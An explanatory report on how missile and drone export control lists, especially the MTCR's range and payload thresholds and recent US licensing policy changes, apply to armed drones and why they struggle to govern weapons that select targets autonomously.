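# How export control categories for drones and missiles shape the governance of autonomous weapons

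## How arms export lists work, and what makes a weapon autonomous

Export controls are national laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Each government names these items in a control list. Entries for flying weapons are based mostly on measurable properties, such as how far a machine can fly and how much it can carry. Governments first agreed on these criteria to slow the spread of missiles, and now also apply them to drones, which are uncrewed aircraft, and to weapons that fall between drones and missiles.

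Some of these machines can also find and attack a target without a person's decision. A working definition of an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, though governments still dispute the exact wording. No binding international instrument deals specifically with armed drones, according to *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter summary from the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Export lists already apply to many armed drones when a seller ships them across a border, so the lists are an obvious place to look for a way to govern autonomy.

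### One export from start to finish

A US company that wants to sell a long-range drone to a foreign air force must first classify it. The State Department's US Munitions List covers military items, while the Commerce Department's Commerce Control List covers less sensitive military items and dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. The company starts with the Munitions List. If that list describes the drone, State Department rules apply and the company doesn't need to check the Commerce list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Order of Review*, the Commerce Department's instructions to exporters. A company that can't tell may ask the State Department for a ruling. The eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction*, in the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out this procedure and requires the department to give Congress 30 days' notice before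 it removes any item from the Munitions List.

If the Munitions List does not describe the drone, the company works through the Commerce list by subject category, then by product group, then entry by entry. Entries in the "600 series", which cover military items that the State Department once controlled, take precedence over ordinary ones. Some entries cover parts that are "specially designed" for a listed item. The definition of that phrase has two steps. The first identifies parts that might qualify, and the second can exclude some of them. An item that matches no entry is labelled EAR99, but it may still need a licence if the buyer, use or destination is restricted.

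The classification determines which licence the company needs. *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles*, in the eCFR, requires anyone who intends to export a Munitions List item to first get approval from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. For more sensitive items, which the rules call significant military equipment, the application must include a signed form DSP-83, in which the buyer agrees not to pass the equipment on, according to a copy of the regulation at Lexaris, a collection of legal texts. Whether an item on the Commerce list needs a licence depends on its entry and destination.

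Officials then have to decide the application, and here they follow a licensing policy. The best-known policy for drones comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of supplier states. For drones in its Category I, which can carry 500 kg for 300 km, officials start from a strong presumption of denial. For those in Category II they judge each case. The regime's guidelines, which the MTCR (2017) handbook reprints, give six factors to weigh:

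- concerns about the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons
- the aims and capabilities of the buyer's missile and space programmes
- what the sale could add to a delivery system for such weapons
- the end use, including the buyer's assurances
- any relevant multilateral agreements
- the risk that terrorists obtain the item.

None of the six concerns how much the machine does without a human.

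If officials approve the sale, conditions still apply after the drone is exported. The buyer needs the directorate's written approval before it resells or retransfers the drone, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Country of ultimate destination and approval of reexports or retransfers* (2021). Where a sale could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the MTCR guidelines call for further assurances from the buyer's government that it will use the item only for the stated purpose and will not modify or copy it without consent. MTCR partners may also ask for the right to inspect the item after shipment. Some military drones are also subject to enhanced monitoring, and a government that buys a Category I drone from the United States must hold periodic consultations about its use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology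 Control Regime Changes* (2025).

### Lists, guidelines and licensing policy

A control list identifies the items that need a licence. The states in an export control regime agree on guidelines for how to treat applications for those items. Licensing policy is a government's instructions to its own officials on how to handle the applications they receive.

Only national law binds an exporter. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that new entries on a regime's list have no effect until each state puts them into its own law. SIPRI describes the regimes' lists and guidelines as only politically binding. This gives governments considerable discretion, which the United States has used in different ways.

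In August 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) changed the national control list by raising the endurance at which national security controls begin for certain drones from 30 minutes to three hours. A drone that can fly for two hours could therefore drop out of those controls without any change to the machine, although the bureau kept its controls on military end uses and end users.

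In September 2025, by contrast, the State Department changed its licensing policy but not the control lists. It announced that it would review requests to export drones much as it reviews requests to export crewed fighter aircraft. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that this removed the strong presumption of denial for certain large drones. The drones still needed a licence, but officials now began from the merits of the sale. The United States had been proposing changes to the regime's own guidelines since 2017, but those require the consent of every member, unlike a change in national policy.

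### The regimes and the US lists

The G7 countries formed the **MTCR** in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. In 1992 the members extended it to delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. It now has 35 members, called partners, and covers both armed and unarmed drones. The MTCR is an informal political understanding that imposes no legal obligations and has no procedure for verifying compliance. Its guidelines absolutely prohibit only the export of production facilities for Category I items. Partners also follow a "no-undercut" policy, under which a partner must consult before making a sale that another partner has refused.

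The **Wassenaar Arrangement** covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and aims to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the Western bloc's Cold War export control body. Its 42 participating states keep two lists. The munitions list has 22 main entries and includes military drones, while the dual-use list covers fields such as electronics, navigation and aerospace. Every six months, participating states report the arms they have transferred to countries outside the group, but each state decides for itself whether to grant an export licence.

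The **US Munitions List** is legally binding and is part of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), issued under the Arms Export Control Act. The act also requires the State Department to maintain a list of all MTCR items that US dual-use controls do not cover, so the regime's annex applies to American exporters by statute.

The **Commerce Control List** is equally binding. It is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers under a 2018 statute. The regulations also contain end-use controls, which can require a licence for a drone that is not on any list if the buyer or the purpose raises concern.

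China, Iran and Israel are among the largest drone exporters but belong to neither regime. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) cites data that rank Turkey first, followed by China, the United States, Iran and Israel. Turkey and the United States belong to both regimes. Other counts give a different order, such as the SIPRI data reported in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026), in which the United States and Iran account for 86% of military drone exports. Russia, the destination of Iran's drones according to those figures, is a member of both regimes.

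Countries outside these regimes may still have export rules. Israel's export law refers to the Wassenaar lists, and Israel informally adheres to the MTCR. China has agreed to apply the MTCR guidelines, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative lists its membership application as under review. China also has its own controls. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) describes a revision covering autopilots and long-endurance drones that took effect on 18 November 2026. The United Arab Emirates' position is less clear. Press and expert reports name it as an exporter of Category I drones, but in 2018 its government told the Congressional Research Service that it neither produced nor exported them and so needed no policy.

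### Cruise missiles, drones and loitering munitions

Disputes over these lists repeatedly involve three kinds of machine. They differ in how they start, fly and end a mission, and in what a person does during it.

| | Cruise missile | Drone | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Launch** | From a ground launcher, ship, submarine or aircraft | From a runway, a catapult or the operator's hand | Usually from a tube, rail or catapult |
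| **Flight** | Wings and an engine carry it along a route to its target | Flies for minutes or for more than a day, on a route the crew can change | Flies over an area while it or its operator looks for a target |
| **Recovery** | None; it destroys itself on impact | Lands and flies again | Usually none, though operators can recover some models if no target appears |
| **Human's role** | Planners choose the target, normally before launch | A remote crew flies or supervises it and, if it carries weapons, decides when to fire | An operator approves the attack, or sets a type of target before launch |

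Export control regimes group drones and missiles differently. The MTCR annex counts cruise missiles as unmanned aerial vehicles, alongside target and reconnaissance drones, so all three face the same range and payload test. Wassenaar states report transfers of military drones together with military aircraft and put missiles under a separate heading.

Better guidance, propulsion and payloads are also making one-way attack drones, which fly to a target and destroy themselves there, more like short-range missiles, according to SIPRI. An exporter can still measure the range of such a weapon, but it is harder to decide which of the three columns it belongs in.

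### Autonomy in flight and autonomy in attack

The word "autonomous" covers two abilities that engineers can build separately. Autonomy in flight means that the machine stays in the air and navigates without a pilot's continuous control. Many civil drones do this with an autopilot that follows satellite waypoints. Autonomy in attack means that the machine uses its sensors and software to select a target and start the attack without a person's approval.

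A weapon can do much of its own guidance without selecting its own target. A cruise missile, for example, may fly itself for hundreds of kilometres to coordinates that a planner entered before launch. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, both guides itself and selects its target. It patrols an area, detects radar emissions and dives on the source, and its operator does not need to know beforehand that the radar is there. Between these two cases are drones that a pilot steers by video until the last stretch, when software takes over and keeps the drone aimed at a target the pilot has chosen and marked.

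Export lists have for years used the word "autonomous" to describe how a drone navigates. The Stimson Center's *UAV Export Controls and Regulatory Challenges* (2015) gives the wording at the time. The Wassenaar dual-use list covered drones with an autonomous flight control and navigation capability, and the MTCR used similar words for drones that also carried a system for spraying more than 20 litres of aerosol. A crop-spraying drone that follows waypoints over a field could meet either description. A weapon that chooses its own targets would meet the Wassenaar description only because of how it navigates.

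US officials go further for ground vehicles and disregard the method of control altogether. In a January 2025 rule, the State Department wrote that "the types of vehicular control and locomotion employed are irrelevant" when an exporter classifies a ground vehicle (Federal Register, 2025). A vehicle the public would call a robot is therefore classified by the same criteria as any other.

Range and payload depend on the airframe, engine and fuel, and an engineer can test or calculate them. Autonomous attack also requires sensors, but software selects the target. A manufacturer could add that software to an already delivered drone without changing its range, payload or endurance.

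Control lists cover some software. According to a 2026 SIPRI paper on AI and export controls, a state can control software if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for a listed item. Under the MTCR annex, approval to export an item also covers later bug fixes, provided they do not otherwise enhance what the item can do. That approval would not cover an update that enabled a drone to select targets.

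But the same SIPRI paper describes how much falls outside these controls. States generally exempt software that is freely available to the public, and they disagree about what "specially designed" means. Most transfers of AI models are electronic, so officials have no shipment to inspect. States also have not agreed on any norm about autonomy in weapons that translates directly into export rules. It is still unclear whether a list based on physical traits can govern autonomy, which lies largely in software. The answer depends as much on what officials can check as on how they word the entry.

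## Range and payload: the missile regime's test

A missile that meets both of the MTCR's thresholds, a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range, could carry a simple nuclear bomb across a small war zone. US defence officials proposed these thresholds in 1983, four years before the regime began.

### Where 500 kg and 300 km came from

In *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, a first-hand history of the negotiations, Richard Speier (1995) explains how officials arrived at these figures. Speier, one of the US negotiators, joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1982 to start its non-proliferation policy office, and spent ten years helping to design, negotiate and implement the regime. Vann Van Diepen, who later led US government work on the regime, cautions in the foreword that the history reflects its author's perspective, including a dislike of the State Department. That perspective is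 a reason to be careful with Speier's view of who helped and who obstructed, but it matters less for the thresholds, which came from a technical discussion in his own department.

On 3 June 1983, a Defense Department working group tentatively defined a nuclear-capable missile by its payload, range and accuracy, according to a passage reprinted by CSIS.

To set the payload threshold, the group relied on an estimate by a staff member of Z Division, a non-proliferation unit at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The estimate was that the lightest nuclear payload the countries of concern were likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group chose 500 kg, near the bottom of that range, so the threshold would catch most missiles able to carry such a weapon.

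For range, the group looked at the Korean peninsula, the smallest theatre to which it expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. Military planners there would want to keep their missiles well back from the demilitarised zone and still reach targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 km.

Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997) also traces the range to compact theatres, but mainly those in the Middle East. Speier is the better source on the number itself because he describes how the group arrived at it. Bowen may still be right about what worried governments by the time they announced the regime, since the Soviet Union had sold Scud missiles to several Arab states.

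For accuracy, the group proposed a circular error probable (CEP) of 10 km at full range, meaning that half of the shots land within 10 km of the target. The group had in mind a 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a spread-out city. If the missile's CEP were much larger than 10 km, the bomb would do significantly less damage.

The group wanted to prohibit exports of complete missiles above these thresholds, of the plants that make them, and possibly of their major subsystems. A country that wanted such a missile would then have to assemble it from smaller parts, which is much harder.

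### What became of the accuracy figure

The regime's entries for complete missiles and drones do not mention accuracy, but the 10 km figure does appear in an entry for guidance sets. A guidance set works out a missile's position and speed and sends corrections to its flight controls. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) places a guidance set in Category I if it can achieve an accuracy of 3.33% of range or better, such as a 10 km CEP at 300 km. The match suggests that negotiators moved the working group's figure from the missile to one of its parts, but the annex does not record where its numbers came from.

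The annex's Category I also includes software specially designed or modified to bring a guidance set up to this accuracy. Governments may treat guidance sets for crewed aircraft, or for missiles with a range under 300 km, as Category II if the exporter accepts limits on quantity and end use.

Accuracy can still affect a complete drone's classification, but only indirectly. Under the annex, a system that contains a Category I item also becomes Category I, unless that item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. A light drone with a sufficiently accurate guidance set could therefore become Category I if the set were also usable in a larger missile.

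The regime's experts still adjust these figures. In 2019 they changed the accuracy parameters for guidance and navigation systems, according to a notice on the MTCR website (Murphy, 2019). But an ordinary satellite receiver can fix a drone's position to within metres, so an error threshold of 10 km no longer separates advanced guidance from the kind in a hobby drone.

### The entries for complete drones and cruise missiles

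The annex dates from 14 March 2024, and its only marked change concerns a type of high-strength steel. The EU still relied on that edition when it updated its own control list in 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

Two entries matter most for drones:

- **Item 1.A.2, in Category I**, covers complete uncrewed aircraft that can deliver at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km.
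- **Item 19.A.2, in Category II**, covers other complete uncrewed aircraft that can fly at least 300 km. It has no minimum payload.

Both entries name cruise missiles together with target and reconnaissance drones. A target drone, used by militaries for gunnery or missile practice, may be unarmed and still fall in the same entry as a cruise missile. A drone that cannot reach 300 km falls outside both entries, though a separate entry covers certain spraying drones at any range.

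The regime now also covers chemical and biological weapons, and a Category II entry without a payload floor suits that wider purpose. Ozga (1994) points out that small rockets, well below the Category I thresholds of 500 kg payload and 300 km range, can carry chemical and biological warheads. The members kept those thresholds and added a strong presumption of denial for any missile, listed or not, if a government judges that the buyer intends to use it to deliver such weapons.

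A listing also affects a drone's parts. A jet engine designed for a drone in either entry needs a licence whatever its thrust.

Neither entry covers crewed aircraft. The guidelines in the MTCR handbook apply to delivery systems "other than manned aircraft" and repeat the exception several times. A fighter-bomber can carry a nuclear weapon much further than 300 km, so the exception has little to do with capability. Bowen reports that a US official gave two reasons for it at the 1987 press conference: missiles offered far greater speed and surprise than aircraft, and governments had no feasible way to control the aircraft market as effectively because it was decades old and worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

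The exception ends when a manufacturer removes the pilot. The handbook explains that item 1.A.2 can include crewed aircraft modified to fly without a pilot, even if they keep the cockpit. The annex also controls the software used to convert them. The test takes people into account only in whether someone is on board, so it treats an aircraft flown by a pilot on the ground the same as one with no pilot at all.

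### How to count payload

The annex defines payload as everything a missile or drone can carry or deliver that it does not use to stay in flight. For a drone, this includes bombs and any bomb racks that can be removed without damaging the drone's structure. It can also include cameras, radars, recording equipment, jammers and recovery parachutes.

A reconnaissance drone could therefore meet the payload threshold without carrying a weapon. If it carried 450 kg of cameras and a removable 60 kg parachute, its payload would be 510 kg.

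The annex has a separate list of what counts as payload for cruise missiles. It includes warheads, fuzes, removable supports and jammers, but does not mention mission sensors or parachutes. The same camera might therefore count as payload on a drone but not on a cruise missile. Although drones and cruise missiles share an entry, an exporter may need to know which one it is selling before it can calculate the payload.

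### How to measure range, and the Black Shaheen dispute

Range is the maximum distance that a machine can travel in stable flight, measured along the ground. The annex adds several rules for drones and cruise missiles:

- The exporter assumes full fuel tanks, a standard atmosphere and no wind.
- The distance is one way, with no allowance for a return flight.
- The exporter uses the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude.
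- Limits on the data link, and restrictions on how the operator may use the machine, do not reduce the range.

Because the annex ignores data-link limits when defining range, autonomy can extend the distance over which a drone is useful without changing its classification. Suppose a drone has fuel for 1,000 km but its operator can control it by radio for only 150 km. Its range under the annex is 1,000 km, and remains so if an engineer enables it to navigate and attack without the radio.

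The rule on altitude addresses a disagreement from the 1990s, when the United Arab Emirates wanted a long-range missile for its aircraft. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that the British government at first blocked an offer from GEC-Marconi because its missile's range was close to the 300 km limit. The government allowed the company to compete after it redesigned the missile to reduce its range.

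The French company Matra offered a different missile, the Black Shaheen. The aviation journalist Douglas Barrie reported that people close to some MTCR governments thought the offer might break the Category I guidelines, at least in spirit. The Emirates ordered 600 in 1997, according to Times Aerospace's *Hitting on missiles*, which describes the Black Shaheen as a modified Anglo-French Storm Shadow. The manufacturer had reduced the range to 290 km and certified a payload below 500 kg.

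Britain was involved because it supplied parts. In January 1999 a British minister told Parliament that the government had issued no licence for the missile or its sub-assemblies, but expected to license sub-assemblies for export to France, subject to technical safeguards (Hansard, 1999).

The governments disagreed about how to measure the range. France and Britain calculated it at sea level and got less than 300 km. The United States calculated it at altitude and got more than 400 km, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* (2020). Both results could be correct, because air is thinner at altitude, so a jet-powered missile meets less drag and goes further on the same amount of fuel.

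France went ahead with the sale over strong US objections. Arms Control Wonk's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011) recounts that the United States then persuaded the other members to tighten the rules in 2002. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the change as a standard method for calculating a cruise missile's range. The current annex follows the American approach, under which an exporter can use a missile's sea-level range only if the missile flies most efficiently at sea level.

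A range above 400 km would by itself put the missile only in Category II. For Category I, it would also have to carry 500 kg for 300 km, and the manufacturer had certified less. The United States may have counted the payload differently, or assumed that the buyer could trade some of the extra range for a heavier load. The published accounts concentrate on altitude and don't explain how the missile would meet the payload threshold.

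A clearer definition did not guarantee stricter export decisions. According to Arms Control Wonk, the news in 2010 that Britain would sell the same missile to Saudi Arabia drew almost none of the expected outcry.

### Trading payload for range

An aircraft can usually carry a heavier load if it takes less fuel. A manufacturer could exploit this by advertising a large drone with a small payload and a very long range. The annex therefore tells governments to account for the trade-off between range and payload. The MTCR handbook explains that a machine's inherent capability may differ significantly from the manufacturer's specifications.

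A simple calculation shows how this works. Engineers estimate the range of a propeller aircraft with the Breguet equation:

**R = (η / gc) × (L/D) × ln(m₀ / m₁)**

Here R is the range, η is the share of the engine's power that the propeller turns into useful thrust, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and c is the mass of fuel the engine burns per unit of energy it produces. L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, m₀ is the take-off mass, and m₁ is the mass once the fuel is gone. The logarithm, ln, accounts for the aircraft becoming lighter as it burns fuel.

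A hypothetical drone weighs 900 kg empty and can take off at up to 1,500 kg, which leaves 600 kg to divide between fuel and payload. If its propeller efficiency is 0.8, its fuel consumption is 0.3 kg per kilowatt-hour and its lift-to-drag ratio is 12, the terms before the logarithm in the Breguet range equation come to about 11,740 km.

The manufacturer advertises the drone with 200 kg of cameras and 400 kg of fuel. Its range is 11,740 × ln(1,500 / 1,100), or about 3,640 km. With a 200 kg payload, it appears to belong in Category II. The buyer then replaces the cameras with a 500 kg weapon and loads only 100 kg of fuel. The range falls to 11,740 × ln(1,500 / 1,400), or about 810 km. The drone therefore meets the Category I test, which is the ability to deliver at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km.

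| Payload | Fuel | Approximate range | Meets the Category I test in this configuration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 400 kg | 3,640 km | No, the payload is too small |
| 350 kg | 250 kg | 2,140 km | No, the payload is too small |
| 500 kg | 100 kg | 810 km | Yes |
| 550 kg | 50 kg | 400 km | Yes |
| 575 kg | 25 kg | 200 km | No, the range is too short |

Because some configurations pass, an official who applies the trade-off rule should treat the drone as Category I however the manufacturer sells it.

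By this calculation, the drone needs only about 38 kg of fuel to fly 300 km. Almost any propeller drone of its size and efficiency that can lift 500 kg plus a little fuel will also pass the range test, so such a drone's category depends mainly on how much it can lift. A real drone would need more fuel to take off, climb and keep a reserve, and its structure would have to bear the heavier weapon and have a suitable place to attach it.

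Those practical limits leave room for disagreement. The handbook mentions changes in fuel load "or via other modifications", but sets no limit on how much rebuilding an official should assume. Two governments could agree on every measurement of a drone and still disagree on whether a buyer could realistically strengthen its wings.

South Korea faced the rule when it planned a drone of its own. The Nautilus Institute's *South Koreas Long Bow* describes an aircraft designed to carry 2,000 kg of fuel. A user could replace some of that fuel with a 500 kg warhead and still fly the drone more than 300 km. The institute thought this might stop the project.

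The rule also helps explain why CSIS calls the Scud the only widespread ballistic missile above the MTCR threshold in 1987, even though Bowen gives the Scud-B's range as 280 km. The Scud-B carries a warhead of nearly a tonne. With a warhead half as heavy, it can fly further than 300 km, so it meets the Category I test.

### Three weapons under the same test

The test can produce very different results, as three current weapons show. The **MQ-9 Reaper** is a large American drone that a remote crew flies and lands. The US Air Force lists an empty weight of 2,223 kg, a fuel capacity of 1,814 kg, and a maximum take-off weight of 4,760 kg. With full tanks and a 500 kg payload, it would weigh 4,537 kg, which is below that maximum. The Air Force lists its range as about 1,850 km. It therefore falls in Category I without any need for the trade-off rule. The handbook likewise says that several medium-altitude,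 long-endurance drones, the MQ-9's class, fall under item 1.A.2.

The **Shahed-136** is an Iranian one-way attack drone. Public estimates put its total weight at about 200 kg, the original version's warhead at 40 to 50 kg, and its range anywhere from roughly 1,000 to 2,500 km. By range and payload it is in Category II, because every range estimate is above 300 km and a 200 kg aircraft could not carry a 500 kg payload even if it traded fuel for explosive. Only the rule on Category I components, such as an accurate guidance set that also fits a larger missile, could put it in Category I.

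The Switchblade 300 is a small American loitering munition that a soldier can carry in a backpack. Its manufacturer, AeroVironment, advertised a range of about 10 km for the original version, which weighs around 2.5 kg with its launch tube. That range is far below the 300 km threshold, and the munition is too light for a reduction in payload to make up the difference, so neither of the regime's entries for complete systems covers it.

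| | Payload | Range | Result by range and payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MQ-9 Reaper** | Up to 1,701 kg | About 1,850 km | Category I |
| **Shahed-136** | About 40–50 kg | Roughly 1,000–2,500 km | Category II |
| **Switchblade 300** | A few kilograms at most | About 10 km | Outside both entries |

These classifications follow the regime's text. A government may still control the Switchblade as a munition under other lists, and since 2020 the United States has interpreted the rules for some large drones differently. Iran, which makes the Shahed-136, is not a member of the regime, so it is not bound by the drone's classification.

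### What range and payload leave out

The MQ-9 returns after a mission, unlike the Shahed-136. The handbook describes design for reuse as the critical difference between cruise missiles and other drones, yet neither entry takes reuse into account, and the one-way definition of range ignores the return flight. One argument for ignoring reuse is that users have converted other drones to carry warheads, as the handbook notes, and on such a mission these drones are in effect cruise missiles. An official who exempted every reusable drone would have to trust the buyer never to use one that way. However, a reusable drone can do much that a missile cannot, including work unrelated to weapons.

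The strong presumption of denial applies whatever the purpose of the sale. The handbook mentions large, high-altitude drones that help scientists forecast hurricanes, and an exporter of such a drone would still have to apply under Category I. According to CSIS, a strict reading of the regime once prevented Israel from selling its defensive Arrow 3 interceptor abroad, because the booster could in principle carry an offensive warhead.

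Precise guidance has also changed conventional attack. CSIS argues that inaccurate missiles needed large warheads to be useful, so a ballistic missile programme was once the best single sign of nuclear ambitions. That connection is now weaker, because a drone with a 50 kg warhead can hit a particular transformer or fuel tank, and a government can use hundreds of them in a conventional campaign. CSIS concludes that the United States should export more missiles and drones to its partners. The same evidence could support stricter control of small, accurate weapons, which face lighter controls because they fall below the 500 kg threshold.

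Range and payload do not indicate who selects the target. The crew of an MQ-9 can watch a target by video and decide whether to fire, but the regime treats the MQ-9 most strictly of the three. A Shahed-136, which typically flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch, is one category lower. A munition the size of a Switchblade could select its own targets and still fall outside both entries.

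The annex controls software specially designed or modified to coordinate more than one subsystem of a listed drone. A program that connects a camera, the flight controls and a weapon release might qualify. If so, it would be a Category I item in an MQ-9 and a Category II item in a Shahed-136. The same program in a munition with a 10 km range would fall outside these software entries, even if it selected and attacked targets without a person's approval.

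## Missile or aircraft: the dispute over large drones

An MQ-9 Reaper still meets the test for Category I of the MTCR, because the members have not changed the category's thresholds. In July 2020, US officials nevertheless stopped applying the strong presumption of denial to drones like it. In September 2025, the State Department went further and began reviewing requests for large drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighters. The United States made both changes in its own licensing policy after failing to persuade the other members to amend the regime.

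Much of the dispute is about whether to compare large drones to cruise missiles or to fighter aircraft. Like cruise missiles, they have no crew and can carry a heavy warhead a long way, but they land and fly again as fighters do.

US officials faced a similar choice about missiles before the MTCR existed. CSIS traces it to the mid-1970s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency began to consider whether to treat surface-to-surface missiles separately from other conventional arms. During talks with the Soviet Union in 1978 and 1979, the agency suggested a list of "weapons of ill repute" with ballistic missiles at the top, but the two governments reached no agreement. In November 1982 the Reagan administration made it US policy to hinder the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, though the president could still approve transfers to friendly countries case by case. From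 then on, officials treated missiles more like the nuclear weapons they might carry than like fighter aircraft, which can also carry them. Officials later treated large drones the same way because the MTCR annex lists them with cruise missiles.

### The proposal to the other members

The United States first raised the issue in a white paper at the MTCR's 2017 plenary, the meeting of all its members. In March 2018 it proposed to the regime's technical experts that members treat some Category I drones as Category II if their maximum speed was below 800 km/h. The following month the Trump administration issued a new arms transfer policy that required the State Department to prepare an initiative on the drone guidelines within 60 days, according to *US Government Aims to Ease Restrictions on Sales*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

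The proposal excluded cruise missiles and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, included a definition of them. Members would have needed the definition because a single annex entry covers both cruise missiles and reusable drones, and under the proposal governments would have had to decide which of the two a system was.

The proposal also specified how to measure speed, which might have prevented another disagreement like the one over the Black Shaheen's range. Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, gives the fullest account in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). The proposal defined maximum speed as the drone's true airspeed, in a standard atmosphere with no wind, at its never-exceed speed or its maximum operating limit. Manufacturers and aviation authorities already set these limits when they certify an aircraft as safe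 to fly, so a licensing officer could look the figure up.

Using a certified speed limit made the test easy to apply, but that limit may be lower than the speed an aircraft can physically reach. The speed rule would therefore have depended on a restriction on how an operator may use the aircraft, which the regime's range rule disregards.

During the negotiations the United States lowered the speed threshold to 700 km/h, which widened the gap between the eligible drones and known cruise missiles. It also excluded drones specially designed for stealth. By July 2020 members had discussed the proposal at meetings that included five of technical experts and two plenaries. Ford said many members supported it, but some did not, and the MTCR decides by consensus. He complained that even one country, such as "a bellicose geopolitical revisionist", could hold up a reform indefinitely. He did not name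 a country, but the description fits Russia better than any other member.

### The July 2020 decision

On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the speed test on its own. Ortagus (2020) announced the decision for the State Department in *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*. The government would use its "national discretion" to treat a selected group of Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. It went back to 800 km/h because Ford saw no need for the wider gap in a national policy that did not apply to cruise missiles.

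The decision changed very little law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *UAV Policy Update* explains that the drones stayed in the same control list entry and still needed a licence for every destination except Canada. In January 2021 the bureau amended its rules for how officials review licence applications. The amendment also covered controlled parts for these drones and foreign-made drones that need a US licence for re-export. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones* reports that the same policy applied to military drones under the State Department's rules.

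Licensing policy changed much more. Officials no longer applied a strong presumption of denial to applications to export slow Category I drones. Ford stressed that they would not presume approval either, and would judge each sale on its merits. The United States would still notify other members of Category I sales in advance and refuse to export production facilities for such drones.

A change in sales is harder to find. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) named Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as possible beneficiaries of the 2020 policy, because the United States had refused both countries drones with large payloads. Five years later, *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole) still listed the Emirates among countries that had struggled to buy the best American drones. The Biden administration had kept the 2020 policy throughout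 its term, so a change of policy doesn't explain the delay.

CSIS offers a bureaucratic explanation. The administration left the detailed guidance to the State Department's non-proliferation offices, and the resulting process added delays and conditions to requests. Some observers had expected little from the start. In the Aviation Week column *An MTCR Change Without Substance*, Trimble doubted officials' assurances that they had removed a critical obstacle.

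### What the speed line did to fast jet drones

Kimball lists the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone, among the large drones below the 800 km/h line. Jet drones built to fly alongside crewed fighters are generally above it because they have to keep up.

A short calculation shows why. Pilots describe the speed of fast aircraft by Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the surrounding air. Sound travels more slowly in cold air. In the standard atmosphere its speed is about 1,225 km/h at sea level and about 1,062 km/h at an altitude of 11 km, so:

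- **At sea level**, 800 km/h is 800 / 1,225, or about Mach 0.65.
- **At 11 km**, 800 km/h is 800 / 1,062, or about Mach 0.75.

A fighter cruising at Mach 0.85 at an altitude of 11 km flies at about 900 km/h. A drone limited to 799 km/h would fall roughly 100 km behind it in an hour. A manufacturer could therefore keep a jet drone designed to accompany fighters below the 800 km/h threshold only by making it worse at that job.

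Kratos's XQ-58A Valkyrie is a well-known drone designed for this role. The 2020 policy left such a drone under the strong presumption of denial if it can carry 500 kg for 300 km. A drone that can carry only a lighter load was already in Category II, so its speed made no difference.

Ford intended this result. He wrote that the speed threshold excluded most uncrewed combat aircraft and was below the speed of known cruise missiles. A fast jet drone can land again, but it is about as hard to intercept as a cruise missile of similar size and speed.

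The speed threshold also affected how autonomous drones were regulated, although none of the officials who defended it gave that as a reason. A fighter pilot cannot steer several other aircraft by remote control while flying one, so drones built to accompany fighters must do much of their own flying. The slower Reaper has a crew on the ground. The 2020 policy thus eased exports of the drone with closer human control and kept the stricter review for drones that depend more on software. Because the policy distinguished drones by speed, a slow drone would still have qualified for the easier review even if its manufacturer had given it software to select its own targets.

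### The January 2025 memorandum

President Biden changed the policy again in his last weeks in office, this time varying it by buyer. He signed National Security Memorandum 28 on 3 January 2025, and the administration announced it four days later. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the memorandum took effect immediately but the government had not released the text.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) publicly describes a memorandum that directed officials to be more flexible when reviewing certain Category I exports to "certain partners with strong export control systems". The memorandum went further than the 2020 decision, which covered only slow drones, because it also applied to military missiles and space launch vehicles. The United States would still refuse to export a complete production facility, and would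 generally not support Category I military missile programmes in countries outside the regime.

The memorandum replaced parts of a 1993 US policy that was stricter than the MTCR guidelines. Van Diepen's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* explains that the United States had traditionally exported no Category I systems to countries outside the regime, a rule the memorandum apparently overturned. Washington had also declined to encourage new missile programmes even in most member countries. Wilson and Swope's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (2025) argues that the older approach had turned a presumption of denial into a policy of denial, even for close allies with no weapons of mass destruction.

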